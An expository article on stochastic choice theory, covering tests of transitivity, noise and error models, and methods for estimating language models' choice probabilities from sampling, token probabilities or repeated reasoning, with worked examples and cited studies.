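# Testing whether noisy choices reveal consistent preferences, in people and in language models

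## Preferences, choice probabilities and sampled answers

People who face the same choice twice often choose differently the second time. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also give different answers to an identically worded question. For about seventy years, economists and psychologists have built probabilistic models of choice to interpret this variation. The chooser may have one firm ranking of the options and make errors in applying it, may move between several rankings, or may have no real ranking. Researchers now run the same tests on language models, partly because these models already negotiate for clients, inform lending decisions and advise households on saving (Buchanan and Foster, 2026, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*), and nobody can write down in advance what a client would want in every case.

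### Three gambles, sixty answers

Gamble A pays $5.00 with a chance of 7 in 24, gamble B pays $4.75 with a chance of 8 in 24, and gamble C pays $4.50 with a chance of 9 in 24. All three come from experiments on people that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama models on these and other gambles. Each prompt described two gambles, asked which one the model chose, and ended with the opening words of a reply, so the model only had to supply the number of a gamble. The study gave each model every pair 20 times in each of six wordings, listing each gamble first ten times. The counts below follow that design but are illustrative, and no real model produced them.

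| Pair | Answers for the first | Answers for the second |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A: 14 | B: 6 |
| B or C | B: 13 | C: 7 |
| A or C | A: 8 | C: 12 |

Going by majorities, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Circles like this appear in real data. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked OpenAI's model gpt-oss-20b which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. It picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it also picked the old woman over the athlete by a strong margin.

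### What a preference is

In choice theory, a preference is a relation that holds between options x and y when x is at least as good as y for the chooser. The chooser strictly prefers x to y if, in addition, y is not at least as good as x. The relation is complete if it holds in at least one direction between any two options. Completeness allows indifference but not a refusal to compare. The relation is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z.

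If a preference over a finite list of options has both properties, one can assign each option x a number u(x) so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. These numbers are a utility representation. Only their order matters, so the scores 3, 2, 1 and the scores 100, 2, 1 describe the same preference. A preference with a cycle has no utility representation, because u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A) would require u(A) to be larger than itself.

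With three options and no ties, there are eight possible patterns of pairwise preference. Six are rankings and two are cycles, so a pattern drawn at random has a 75% chance of being a consistent ranking. This chance falls quickly as the number of options grows. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models trade-offs among seven moral principles. For seven options, they count 5,040 rankings among 2,097,152 patterns, or 0.24%.

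People usually worry about cyclic preferences because of the money pump. Someone who holds C, and who prefers B to C, A to B and C to A, will pay a little for each of three swaps and end up holding C again with less money. Buchanan and Foster note that if a language model is choosing on behalf of a client, the client loses the money.

### Why transitivity is silent about percentages

The money pump requires a chooser with a definite preference for A over B, but the chooser in the table picked A 14 times out of 20. As Song and colleagues stress, transitivity is an algebraic condition with no random quantities. A preference either meets the condition or fails it, and the definition does not include choice frequencies such as 70%.

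When the three questions are asked in repeated rounds, a single round proves very little, whether or not its answers form a circle. Suppose the answers are independent of each other and the true chances match the table: 0.70 for A over B, 0.65 for B over C, and 0.60 for C over A. The three answers then form a circle, in one direction or the other, with probability 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.35 × 0.40, or about 0.32. Someone who firmly ranks A over B over C, but slips on one answer in ten, still produces a circle in 9% of rounds. Someone who tosses a fair coin at every question produces a circle in only 25% of rounds, and so looks transitive in the other 75%.

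Going further requires a rule that links preferences to choice probabilities. A choice probability is the chance that the chooser picks an option from a given set under fixed conditions. A choice frequency is the share of a finite number of trials in which the chooser picked that option, and it only estimates the probability. A was chosen in 14 of 20 trials, a frequency of 0.70, but the underlying probability could easily be 0.60 or 0.80. The circle in the table also depends on C being chosen over A in 12 of 20 trials, and a fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time.

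Even if the frequencies matched the probabilities exactly, whether the model's preferences counted as consistent would depend on how "prefers" is defined. If "the model prefers x to y" means that it picks x at least half the time, the table shows a cycle and no ranking fits it. Wasson and colleagues also test a stricter rule, under which the model must pick x at least nine times in ten, and by that standard the table contains no preferences. The same table could also come from a model that draws a ranking at random for each question and follows it without error. If it draws A-B-C 40% of the time, C-A-B 30%, B-C-A 25% and C-B-A 5%, then A beats B in 70% of the answers, B beats C in 65%, and C beats A in 60%, as in the table, although every answer follows a transitive ranking.

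The same difficulty affects the evidence on people. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined Tversky's data and argued that there was still no unambiguous evidence of individuals with intransitive preferences.

### How a language model produces an answer

With people, the process that generates the choice probabilities is out of sight. With a language model, the last step at least is open to inspection. A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, single characters or numbers from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in that vocabulary. A formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities:

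P(i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The software then draws one token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The draw is the only random step. The prompt and the model determine the logits, so in principle the same prompt gives the same logits every time.

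Suppose the model is about to answer the question about A and B, with A listed as gamble 1. The token "1" has a logit of 3.10, the token "2" has a logit of 2.25, and every other token is negligible. At a temperature of 1, exp(3.10) is about 22.2 and exp(2.25) is about 9.5, so the probability of "1" is 22.2 / 31.7, or 0.70. At a given temperature, this probability depends only on the gap between the two logits, here 0.85, so adding ten to both would not change it. Halving the temperature doubles the effective gap to 1.70 and raises the probability to about 0.85 without changing the logits, which complicates any test based on percentages.

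### Three ways to get a choice probability

The most direct method, used to produce the table, is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. It works on any model, including those whose inner workings the developer keeps private, and Buchanan and Foster used it for most of the private models in their study. But small samples give imprecise estimates. If the true probability is 0.70, the standard error of a frequency from 20 answers is about 0.10, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 2,000 answers. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found that the most probable choices of nine models settled quickly under repeated sampling, in questions about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. A small sample may therefore be enough to identify the top option, but a test that has to distinguish 0.60 from 0.50 needs a larger one.

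The repeated answers also have to be independent. Song and colleagues got different answers by changing the seed, a number that fixes the random draws. The same seed with the same prompt should return the same answer, and their published list of ten seeds contains one number twice. If the list is accurate, each prompt yielded nine independent answers and one copy. The 20 answers per pair also combine prompts that list A first with prompts that list A second, and a model with a position bias (a tendency to pick an option for its place or label in the prompt) has a different choice probability for each order.

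The second method reads the probabilities of the first token directly instead of sampling an answer. Wasson and colleagues labelled their two options "1" and "2", asked for a number only, and took the probability of each label as the choice probability. One query then gives the choice probability, which an experimenter with human subjects can only approximate through repeated trials. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) likewise treats token probabilities as a good approximation to the frequencies that many identical queries would produce. The first obstacle is limited access to these probabilities. Wasson and colleagues could see only the five most probable tokens from GPT-5.2 and 20 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they left out Anthropic's Claude because it does not provide token probabilities.

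The first token of a model's reply may not be its answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. The reply may open with a phrase such as "I believe", so that the label comes later, or with "A" as an English article, as in "A possible answer could be C". Supplying the start of the reply, as Song and colleagues did, removes much of the problem. They had reason to do this, because one base model (a model without the later training that makes it follow instructions), when left to continue freely, wrote that it chose gamble 1, then that it chose gamble 2, then that it chose neither.

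Researchers usually rescale the probabilities of the labels so that they add up to 1. This discarded little in the five models Wasson and colleagues studied, because the two labels already held more than 98% of the probability on average. In Buchanan and Foster's study, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters put about a quarter of its probability on tokens outside the menu, so its rescaled probabilities leave out a good deal of what it might have written.

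Neither reading is much use for a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) states explicitly that first-token probabilities do not measure the probability of the answer that such a model eventually gives. Reading the probability of the final token instead does not help either. Suppose that 14 of 20 reasoning texts lead to A and six to B, and that each makes its conclusion almost certain. The probability of A at the final token would then be near 1 or near 0, depending on the text, and never 0.70. The choice probability is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written. The practical way to estimate it is the third method, in which the model reasons afresh many times and the final answers are counted. Chawla and colleagues did this with their reasoning models, discarding the replies from which they could not extract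 a choice.

These methods can disagree about the same model. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work from the same year by Tak and colleagues, who tested models against the standard axioms of expected utility, including transitivity. They found that violations were widespread, but that models complied substantially better when they used more reasoning tokens. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off in all five of their models because they needed the first token, and they leave open whether deliberation would have made the choices more transitive. A claim about what a model prefers therefore has to specify how the researcher obtained the answers.

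Whichever method is used, the table contains choice probabilities or estimates of them, and describing these as preferences is an interpretation. Wasson and colleagues say that treating a first-token probability as a preference is an assumption. Chawla and colleagues claim only that a model behaves as if orderings lay behind its choices. Buchanan and Foster ask whether a model's default is "stable enough to be treated as a preference at all". The tests of stochastic choice are meant to specify when a table of choice probabilities justifies saying "it prefers x".

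## Four explanations of why the same question gets different answers

Suppose someone is asked "x or y?" many times and picks x 60% of the time. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) compares economists' three standard explanations for this. The person may have changing tastes, make mistakes in applying stable tastes, or vary the answers on purpose. A fourth explanation, at least as plausible for language models, is that the model has no preference between x and y, and some feature of the question, such as the order of the options, decides the answer.

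### How each explanation reaches 60:40

One explanation is that the chooser has a fixed ranking, x above y, but makes errors. In the simplest version, the error rate e is the same for every pair, so P(x over y) = 1 − e, and e = 0.4 produces a 60/40 split.

More often, researchers assume that errors grow rarer as the options move apart in value. The score-plus-noise model works this way. Each option has a fixed score u, random noise ε enters at each choice, and the chooser takes x if u(x) − u(y) + ε > 0. If the noise follows a logistic curve, P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the gap between the scores. A gap of 0.405 gives 60:40, and a gap of 2 gives 88:12. Psychologists get a similar pattern from the drift diffusion model, in which evidence builds up step by step:

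X(t) = X(t − 1) + α(u(x) − u(y)) + ε(t)

The chooser takes x once X rises above a threshold b, and y once it falls below −b. If the score gap adds 0.02 to X at each step, the noise has a variance of 1 per step and b is 10, the chooser takes x about 60% of the time.

The chooser may also draw a new ranking for each question, as in the earlier example with three gambles. In this mixture-of-rankings model, P(x over y) is the total probability of the rankings that place x above y. If that total is 0.6, the chooser picks x 60% of the time and y 40% of the time, and neither answer is an error.

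A chooser who is indifferent between x and y, or unable to compare them, could decide with a weighted coin. Deliberate mixing requires a reason to prefer the mixture to either option. Agranov and Ortoleva take theirs from the "cautious stochastic choice" model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, in which the chooser has several utility functions, works out the sure sum worth as much as the gamble under each one, and judges the gamble by the smallest of these sums. In a simplified example, x scores 10 by one standard and 4 by another, y scores 2 and 11, and the chooser judges everything by its lower score. Then x is worth 4 and y is worth 2. A mixture with a 60% chance of x scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 by the first standard and 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 11 = 6.8 by the second. Any other mixture scores below 6.8 by one of the standards, so this chooser wants exactly 60:40.

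Finally, the answer may depend only on how the question is presented. Someone who always takes the option listed first will choose x 60% of the time if the experimenter lists x first in 60% of the trials. Someone who responds only to the wording will do the same if six out of ten wordings steer them towards x.

Repeated choices between one pair of options yield a single number, the proportion of times one option is chosen, and each of these models can be fitted to match it. Researchers need other data to distinguish between the models.

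| Explanation | Further data | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at a constant rate | Other pairs, some with an obviously better option | The same error rate everywhere |
| Errors that depend on the gap | Pairs with separately estimated scores | Fewer changes of answer as the gap widens |
| Changing ranking | The same question twice in each session | Agreement within sessions, disagreement between them |
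| Indifference or indecision | All pairs and larger sets of options | A consistent pattern in which options never win |
| Deliberate mixing | Repeats that the chooser knows about, or the offer of a coin flip | Continued mixing, and some takers for the coin |
| Features of the question | New orders and wordings | Answers that follow the feature |

### Reading motives from the choice probabilities

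*Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) examines what can be inferred about motives from the probability of choosing each option from every possible menu. It does not cover mistakes, changing tastes or deliberate mixing.

Their criterion for indifference depends only on which options have a positive probability of being chosen. A chooser meets it if there is a complete and transitive preference under which, in every menu, these options are exactly the best ones. Suppose a chooser splits evenly between x and y and between x and z, but always takes y over z. Indifference would make x equal to both y and z, so y and z would also be equal, which contradicts always choosing y. Indecision fits these choices, because a person may be sure that y is better than z and still find x hard to compare with either.

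To distinguish indifference from indecision, Ok and Tserenjigmid compare x and y with all the other options. If the chooser is indifferent between x and y, anything strictly better than x must also be strictly better than y, and likewise for anything strictly worse. In the example, y is strictly better than z but x is not, so the chooser is undecided between x and y.

Under experimentation, the chooser knows which option is best but occasionally tries another, and tries worse options no more often than better ones. Suppose the chooser ranks x above y and y above z, and takes the best available option with probability 0.6 and the second best with probability 0.4. The chooser then picks the better option in each pair 60% of the time, but never picks z when all three are available. Neither indifference nor indecision can produce this pattern, because when both options in every pair have some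 chance of being chosen, both explanations require the same of all three options offered together.

Ok and Tserenjigmid stress that these criteria are only necessary conditions, and the one for indifference is very weak. Any chooser who gives every option some chance in every menu meets it. Even a 99:1 split passes, although Ok and Tserenjigmid think such a split more plausibly reflects a strict preference with occasional slips. The criterion is useless for label probabilities taken straight from a language model, because the softmax gives every token a positive probability at any temperature above zero. The criterion for experimentation is more demanding because it also uses the order of the probabilities. Suppose x splits evenly with y and with z, but y is more probable than z both when only those two are offered and when all three are. Experimentation then fails even though every probability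 is positive.

### What people do when they know a question will return

Agranov and Ortoleva tested deliberate mixing on 80 students in Los Angeles. Each question offered a choice between two gambles with payoffs in tokens worth five cents each. In one of the hard questions, one gamble paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal chances, and the other paid 32, 45, 45 or 56, each with a chance of one in four. The students answered each of ten questions three times, spaced far apart and without warning that it would repeat, and a fourth time with the extra option of a coin flip that cost one token. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, this time knowing about the repetition. The experimenters paid for one round drawn at random from both parts.

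Agranov and Ortoleva's design depends on the assumptions that tastes do not change between repeats in a row and that people gather no new evidence about a question they have just answered. If both assumptions hold, errors and changing rankings should produce the same answer three times, and only deliberate mixing should produce different ones.

When the repeats were far apart, 90% of the students changed an answer at least once, and 71% did so when the repeats came in a row. Nearly all the changes were on the hard questions, where neither gamble was clearly better. Under the assumption, only deliberate mixing could explain the behavior of 61% of the students. Another 23% varied their answers only when the repeats were far apart, and 6% never varied them. At least once, 29% of the students chose the costly coin. Two coders agreed on how to classify the written explanations of 52 students who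 had varied their answers when the repeats came in a row, and 41 of these students said they had done it on purpose, mostly to hedge. The pattern also held at higher stakes, with 13 of 26 students at the California Institute of Technology giving different answers to one question asked three times in a row when payoffs were ten times larger.

Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that someone whose tastes change at random, even between consecutive repeats, would produce the same data. Response times give their own explanation some support. On hard questions, people took a median of seven seconds to answer the first of the consecutive repeats and two seconds to answer the later ones, about the time needed to move the mouse. But people also speed up as they get used to the screen, an alternative explanation that Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*

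Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to mix their answers when an experiment makes the possibility obvious, but deny that this explains ordinary inconsistency. They attribute that to strength of preference, meaning that people err more when two options are close in value. Agranov and Ortoleva had argued that whether a question was hard predicted changed answers better than the difference in expected utility did. However, the average payoffs of the options differed by at most 7.25 tokens in their hard questions and by about 15 to 60 in their easy ones, and no question with a clear trade-off fell in between. Labeling a question hard therefore largely meant that its options had similar average payoffs.

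Alós-Ferrer and colleagues showed 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs of gambles, 30 of them new, four times each, never showing the same pair twice in a row. They used 20 other pairs to estimate each student's utility function. Students answered more consistently on pairs with a larger average gap in expected utility, with a correlation of 0.71. For every pair, the students then chose one of five urns, each holding four balls, and the mix of balls set the chance of getting each gamble. A student who had been varying their answers on purpose could now choose the same mixture directly.

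Students ordered a mixture in 945 cases, and the urn matched their earlier four answers in only 144 of these, or 15%. That is far below the roughly 40% of exact matches expected if students had drawn four independent answers at the odds they wanted. The published counts show that in 581 of the 945 cases, the student had earlier given the same answer all four times. Of the 716 cases where the earlier answers varied, students ordered an urn with no mixture in 352.

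Another experiment offered 221 people recruited online a coin flip to make their choice, at several prices. They took a free flip 12% of the time and a costly one 4.5% of the time, and 165 of them never paid for one. Most of those who noticed that questions were repeated said they had tried to be consistent. But how often people randomize seems to depend heavily on how the experimenter offers the option. In *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023), people could randomize in every row of a list of choices, and most did so in most of the questions, over wide ranges of values.

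Strength of preference does not easily explain the answers to one pair that both experiments used, 98 tokens for certain against 103 tokens for certain. The two amounts are so close that noise added to the scores should often change the answer, yet only four of the 103 students in Zurich ever changed theirs. A constant error rate near 40% fits this result even less well. The changing-ranking explanation fits it well, because a person whose attitude to risk varies from one trial to the next still always prefers more money. For ordinary repeats, then, the evidence favours noise that depends on how close the options are over deliberate mixing, provided that the noise has little effect when one option is obviously worse.

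### Telling an error from a changed preference

A person who answers x in one session and y in the next may have slipped or may have changed their mind. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, separates the two by asking the same question twice within each session, with many other questions in between. His model assumes that the true preference stays put within a session but may change between sessions, and that errors hit each answer independently. Let p be the probability that the person truly prefers x in a given session, and let e, which is below one half, be the probability of an error. Then:

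P(x, then x) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(x, then y) = P(y, then x) = e(1 − e)

P(y, then y) = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²

Someone who answers x twice either prefers x and makes no error, or prefers y and errs both times. Someone who changes their answer within a session makes exactly one error, whichever option they prefer, so the middle line does not depend on p.

Here are two people, Ana and Ben, over 100 sessions each, with numbers adapted from Birnbaum's.

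| Answers within a session | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| x, then x | 36 | 50 |
| x, then y | 24 | 10 |
| y, then x | 24 | 10 |
| y, then y | 16 | 30 |

Ana and Ben both pick x in 60% of their answers. For Ana, e(1 − e) = 0.24, so her error rate e is 0.4. The overall share of x answers is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, where p is the share of sessions in which the person really prefers x. Solving for p gives p = (0.6 − e) / (1 − 2e). For Ana, p = 1, so she always prefers x. For Ben, e(1 − e) = 0.10, so e is about 0.11 and p is about 0.63. He makes few errors, but he really prefers y in more than a third of the sessions.

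The model requires the two kinds of change to be equally common, so data can also refute it. If "y, then x" occurred in 25 sessions and "x, then y" in 5, no values of p and e would fit.

Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, used repeated questions in this way to study choices between gambles where one option is better but doesn't look better. In an example from earlier work, the first gamble offers a 90% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $14 and a 5% chance of $12. The second offers an 85% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12. The first gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, yet more than half the undergraduates in that study chose the second. Birnbaum and Bahra found that most individuals still chose the worse gamble in problems like this after the correction for random error, so people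 can answer consistently and still choose the worse option.

There is also direct evidence that people's preferences change between sessions. Birnbaum reports people who reversed their answers to all 20 questions from one block of trials to another. If the answers were independent draws, the chance of this would be at most one in a million for any given pair of blocks, even if the person were equally likely to give either answer to each question.

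This matters a great deal for tests of transitivity. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in half of the sessions, and has the opposite cycle of preferences in the other half. Across all sessions, they choose each option in a pair half the time, as they would if they drew one of the six possible rankings at random for each choice. Birnbaum therefore objects to tests that use only the choice frequencies for each pair, including those that Regenwetter and colleagues ran on their small replication of Tversky's experiment. He reanalysed the data from that replication and concluded that they violate independence. Cha, Regenwetter and others replied that these violations do not replicate, but Birnbaum disputes this.

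### Asking a language model twice

The obvious way to repeat a question to a language model is to send the same prompt in a separate request, or call. Each answer is an independent draw from the same distribution if the model, prompt and settings stay the same, each call uses fresh randomness, and the software carries no memory between calls. If the model chooses x with probability 0.6 and y with probability 0.4, two calls both return x with probability 0.36, both return y with probability 0.16, and disagree with probability 0.48.

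These are Ana's numbers. Apart from sampling error, Birnbaum's formulas will give p = 1 and e = 0.4 for any model with a 60:40 split, however it arrives at its answers. A model that drew a new ranking at the start of every call and followed it perfectly would get the same estimates. The design produces this result, so a researcher who interprets it as "one true preference and a 40% error rate" has learned nothing beyond the original 60%.

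Grouping the calls by wording changes the estimate without solving the problem. If six of ten wordings always produce x and the other four always produce y, two calls with the same wording always agree. The formulas then give p = 0.6 and e = 0, as if the chooser's preference changed and it never made errors, when in fact the wording alone determines each answer.

A researcher could instead ask the question twice within one conversation, with other questions in between, as Birnbaum does with people. But the model's first answer is then part of the text from which it computes the second. Suppose a model with no ranking first chooses x with probability 0.60 and y with probability 0.40. The second time, it copies its earlier answer with probability 7/12 and otherwise chooses again with the original probabilities. It then gives "x, then x" with probability 0.36 + 0.24 × 7/12 = 0.50, "x, then y"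 and "y, then x" with probability 0.10 each, and "y, then y" with probability 0.30. These probabilities exactly match Ben's table, so a researcher using the formulas would wrongly infer a preference that changes between conversations, when the model is only copying some of its earlier answers.

People may remember their first answers too, which is why experimenters ask other questions in between. But a person's mood can also last through a session and shape both answers without appearing in either. An ordinary language model works only from the text so far, so nothing else can carry over from one answer to the next. If an experimenter typed the first answer into the transcript, the model would respond exactly as if it had produced that answer itself. In the copying example, the model picks x the second time with probability 0.83 after an x and 0.25 after a y, whoever wrote the first answer.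 Repeating a question within a conversation therefore measures how earlier text affects later answers and cannot reveal a separate preference behind both.

Models that reason before answering allow a closer counterpart to Birnbaum's session. The researcher samples one reasoning text, stops just before the final answer, and draws that answer twice. The two draws share the reasoning and are otherwise independent, which Birnbaum has to assume for people. If every text clearly favours one option, and texts favouring x do so as strongly as texts favouring the alternative, then p is the share of texts that favour x and e is the chance that the final answer goes against the reasoning.

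## Tests for one ranking blurred by noise

If a chooser has a single ranking and its answers vary only because of noise, the choice probabilities for different pairs constrain one another. With three options, the probabilities of choosing x over y and y over z limit the probability of choosing x over z. How tight the limit is depends on what one assumes about the noise.

### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

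Suppose that P(x over y) ≥ 1/2 and P(y over z) ≥ 1/2. The three standard conditions then require the following:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: P(x over z) ≥ 1/2
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: P(x over z) ≥ min[P(x over y), P(y over z)]
- Strong stochastic transitivity: P(x over z) ≥ max[P(x over y), P(y over z)]

The requirement applies to any three options, however they are labelled x, y and z. If P(x over y) is 0.80 and P(y over z) is 0.70, whether the choices meet the requirement depends on P(x over z).

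| P(x over z) | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | fails | fails | fails |
| 0.60 | passes | fails | fails |
| 0.75 | passes | passes | fails |
| 0.85 | passes | passes | passes |

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) defines the moderate form slightly more strictly. P(x over z) must exceed the smaller of the other two probabilities unless all three are equal, so a P(x over z) of 0.70 would fail if the other two were 0.80 and 0.70. No finite number of answers can distinguish the two definitions.

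Three choice probabilities, each drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, would pass the weak form 75% of the time, the moderate form 50% and the strong form 25%. The 75% matches the rate for the random patterns of preference described earlier. The gaps between the conditions widen with more options. He and Natenzon count the possible orders, from largest to smallest, of the choice probabilities in a table. With three options, the moderate form allows two thirds of the orders that the weak form allows. That share falls to less than a quarter with four options and less than one in 17 with five.

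### A utility that predicts every majority choice

The weak form holds exactly when one can give each option x a score u(x) such that u(x) ≥ u(y) if and only if P(x over y) ≥ 1/2. Psychologists call this the weak utility model.

To see why, say that x is "level" with y if the chooser picks x over y at least half the time. This relation is complete because P(x over y) and P(y over x) add up to 1, and the weak form makes it transitive. It therefore has a utility representation, like any complete and transitive preference over a finite list. For example, u(x) can be the number of options, including x itself, with which x is level. Conversely, if suitable scores exist, u(x) ≥ u(y) and u(y) ≥ u(z) imply u(x) ≥ u(z), so the weak form holds.

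This method gives x, y and z the scores 3, 2 and 1 when the probabilities are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and the same scores when they are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.51. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, object that this treats a choice probability of 0.51 as the same preference as one of 0.99.

The weak form allows a separate, unrelated error rate for each pair, provided that each rate is below one half. Someone who ranks x above y above z and errs 20%, 30% and 40% of the time on the three pairs chooses the higher-ranked option with probabilities 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. People can therefore pass while making many errors. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, a study of moral choices, all 28 participants satisfied the weak utility model, but a version with tighter limits on the error rates performed poorly.

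Failing the weak form is more informative, because it rules out every model in which the chooser has one ranking and follows it more often than not on each pair. The chooser may still follow different rankings on different occasions, as in the earlier mixture of rankings for gambles A, B and C, which produced a majority cycle without any errors. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore recommend abandoning the weak form as a test of whether an individual's preferences are transitive.

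### From scores and noise to choice probabilities

The score-plus-noise model makes more precise predictions if we specify the noise. Let each option have its own random term ε. The chooser picks x over y if u(x) + ε(x) > u(y) + ε(y), or equivalently, ε(y) − ε(x) < u(x) − u(y).

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone, writing in 1927, assumed normally distributed noise. If the terms are independent and have standard deviations σ(x) and σ(y), their difference is also normal, with variance σ(x)² + σ(y)². Dividing by the standard deviation gives

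P(x over y) = Φ( (u(x) − u(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. With a score gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for both options, P(x over y) is Φ(0.71), or 0.76.

The Bradley–Terry model follows from a different noise distribution, the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that ε falls below t is exp(−exp(−t)). Let d = u(x) − u(y). If x's noise happens to equal t, then x wins whenever y's noise is below t + d, which has probability exp(−exp(−t − d)). Averaging this over all values of t, with the substitution s = exp(−t), gives

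P(x over y) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−s) exp(−s·exp(−d)) ds = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

This is the logistic formula given earlier for the score-plus-noise model. If we write v for exp(u), it becomes the usual Bradley–Terry formula, P(x over y) = v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)), in which each option's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, v.

Under Bradley–Terry, the odds multiply. If P(x over y) is 0.80 and P(y over z) is 0.70, the odds are 4 to 1 and 7 to 3, so the odds of x over z must be 28 to 3, a probability of 0.903. The value 0.85 in the table passes the strong form but breaks this rule. Another way to state the rule, which He and Natenzon credit to the psychologist Duncan Luce, is that independent answers to the three questions are as likely to form a circle in one direction as in the other.

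Thurstone's model with equal standard deviations predicts 0.914 in the same case. Distinguishing 0.914 from 0.903 would take thousands of answers, so researchers usually choose whichever model is more convenient.

### Why equal noise implies the strong form

Assume that the noise is independent across options and has the same distribution for each, whatever its shape. Then ε(y) − ε(x) has the same distribution for every pair and is symmetric around zero. Suppose also that its cumulative distribution function, F, is strictly increasing, as it is for normal and Gumbel noise. Then P(x over y) = F(u(x) − u(y)), and F(0) = 1/2.

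If P(x over y) and P(y over z) are both at least 1/2, neither score gap is negative. The gap between x and z is the sum of these two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. Since F is increasing, P(x over z) is at least as large as either other probability, as the strong form requires. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for x, y and z and standard deviations of 1, Thurstone's model gives 0.76 for both P(x over y) and P(y over z), and 0.92 for P(x over z).

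Passing the strong form doesn't prove that the noise is equal, though, once there are four options. Take w, x, y and z with these choice probabilities:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| w over | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| x over | | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| y over | | | 0.60 |

Every set of three options passes. But w beats x more often than y beats z, so if the noise is equal, the gap between w and x must be larger than the gap between y and z. Adding the gap between x and y to both makes the gap from w to y larger than the gap from x to z. P(w over y) must then exceed P(x over z), but the first is 0.80 and the second is 0.85.

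According to *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo showed that the strong form amounts to an independence condition: if x is chosen over one alternative at least as often as y is, the same must hold for every other alternative. Each option then has a single level of quality, and comparing two options with any third shows which of the two is higher.

### When some options are noisier than others

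Some options are harder to evaluate than others. Suppose that x, y and z have scores of 2, 1 and 0, but that x is unfamiliar, so its noise has a standard deviation of 3, while the figure for y and z is 0.1. Thurstone's formula gives

P(x over y) = Φ(1 / √9.01) = Φ(0.33) ≈ 0.63

P(y over z) = Φ(1 / √0.02) = Φ(7.07) ≈ 1.00

P(x over z) = Φ(2 / √9.01) = Φ(0.67) ≈ 0.75

The strong form would require the last number to be about 1.00, so these choices fail it badly, even though the scores are fixed, with x highest and z lowest. Comparing x and y by their results against z would also give the wrong order, because y beats z almost every time and x beats z only three times in four.

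The moderate form still holds, and it holds for any standard deviations. Write s(x, y) for √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²), the spread of the noise in the comparison between x and y. Adding 2σ(y)² to s(x, z)² gives s(x, y)² + s(y, z)², which is no larger than the square of s(x, y) + s(y, z). Hence

s(x, z) ≤ s(x, y) + s(y, z)

Let a be the score gap between x and y, and b the gap between y and z, neither of them negative. Then

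(a + b) / s(x, z) ≥ (a + b) / (s(x, y) + s(y, z))

The right-hand side is a weighted average of a / s(x, y) and b / s(y, z), which determine the two shorter comparisons, so it cannot be smaller than both. Applying Φ to each side gives the moderate form.

The proof uses the noise spreads only as if they were distances, for which a direct route is never longer than a detour. He and Natenzon show how far this idea reaches. They study models of the form

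P(x over y) = F( (u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y) )

where F is increasing and symmetric, so that F(t) = 1 − F(−t), and d is a distance between options that measures how different they are. A table of choice probabilities fits some model of this kind if and only if it satisfies their moderate form. One half of this result extends a short proof that Henry Halff gave in 1976. For the other half, He and Natenzon take any table that passes and construct scores and distances that reproduce it. If d can be any positive number for each pair, without behaving like a distance, the models fit exactly the tables that pass the weak form. If d is 1 for every pair, the result is the equal-noise formula.

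The general result also covers noise that two options share. He and Natenzon retell an example of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The same bicycle with a bell is clearly better than the plain one, but the child still hesitates between it and the pony. Suppose the bell adds 0.1 to the score and most of the noise affects both bicycles alike, so the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of only 0.05, compared with 1 for a bicycle and the pony. The child then picks the bicycle with the bell over the plain one 98% of the time, and over the pony 54% of the time. The strong form would require the child to pick it over the pony at least 98% of the time.

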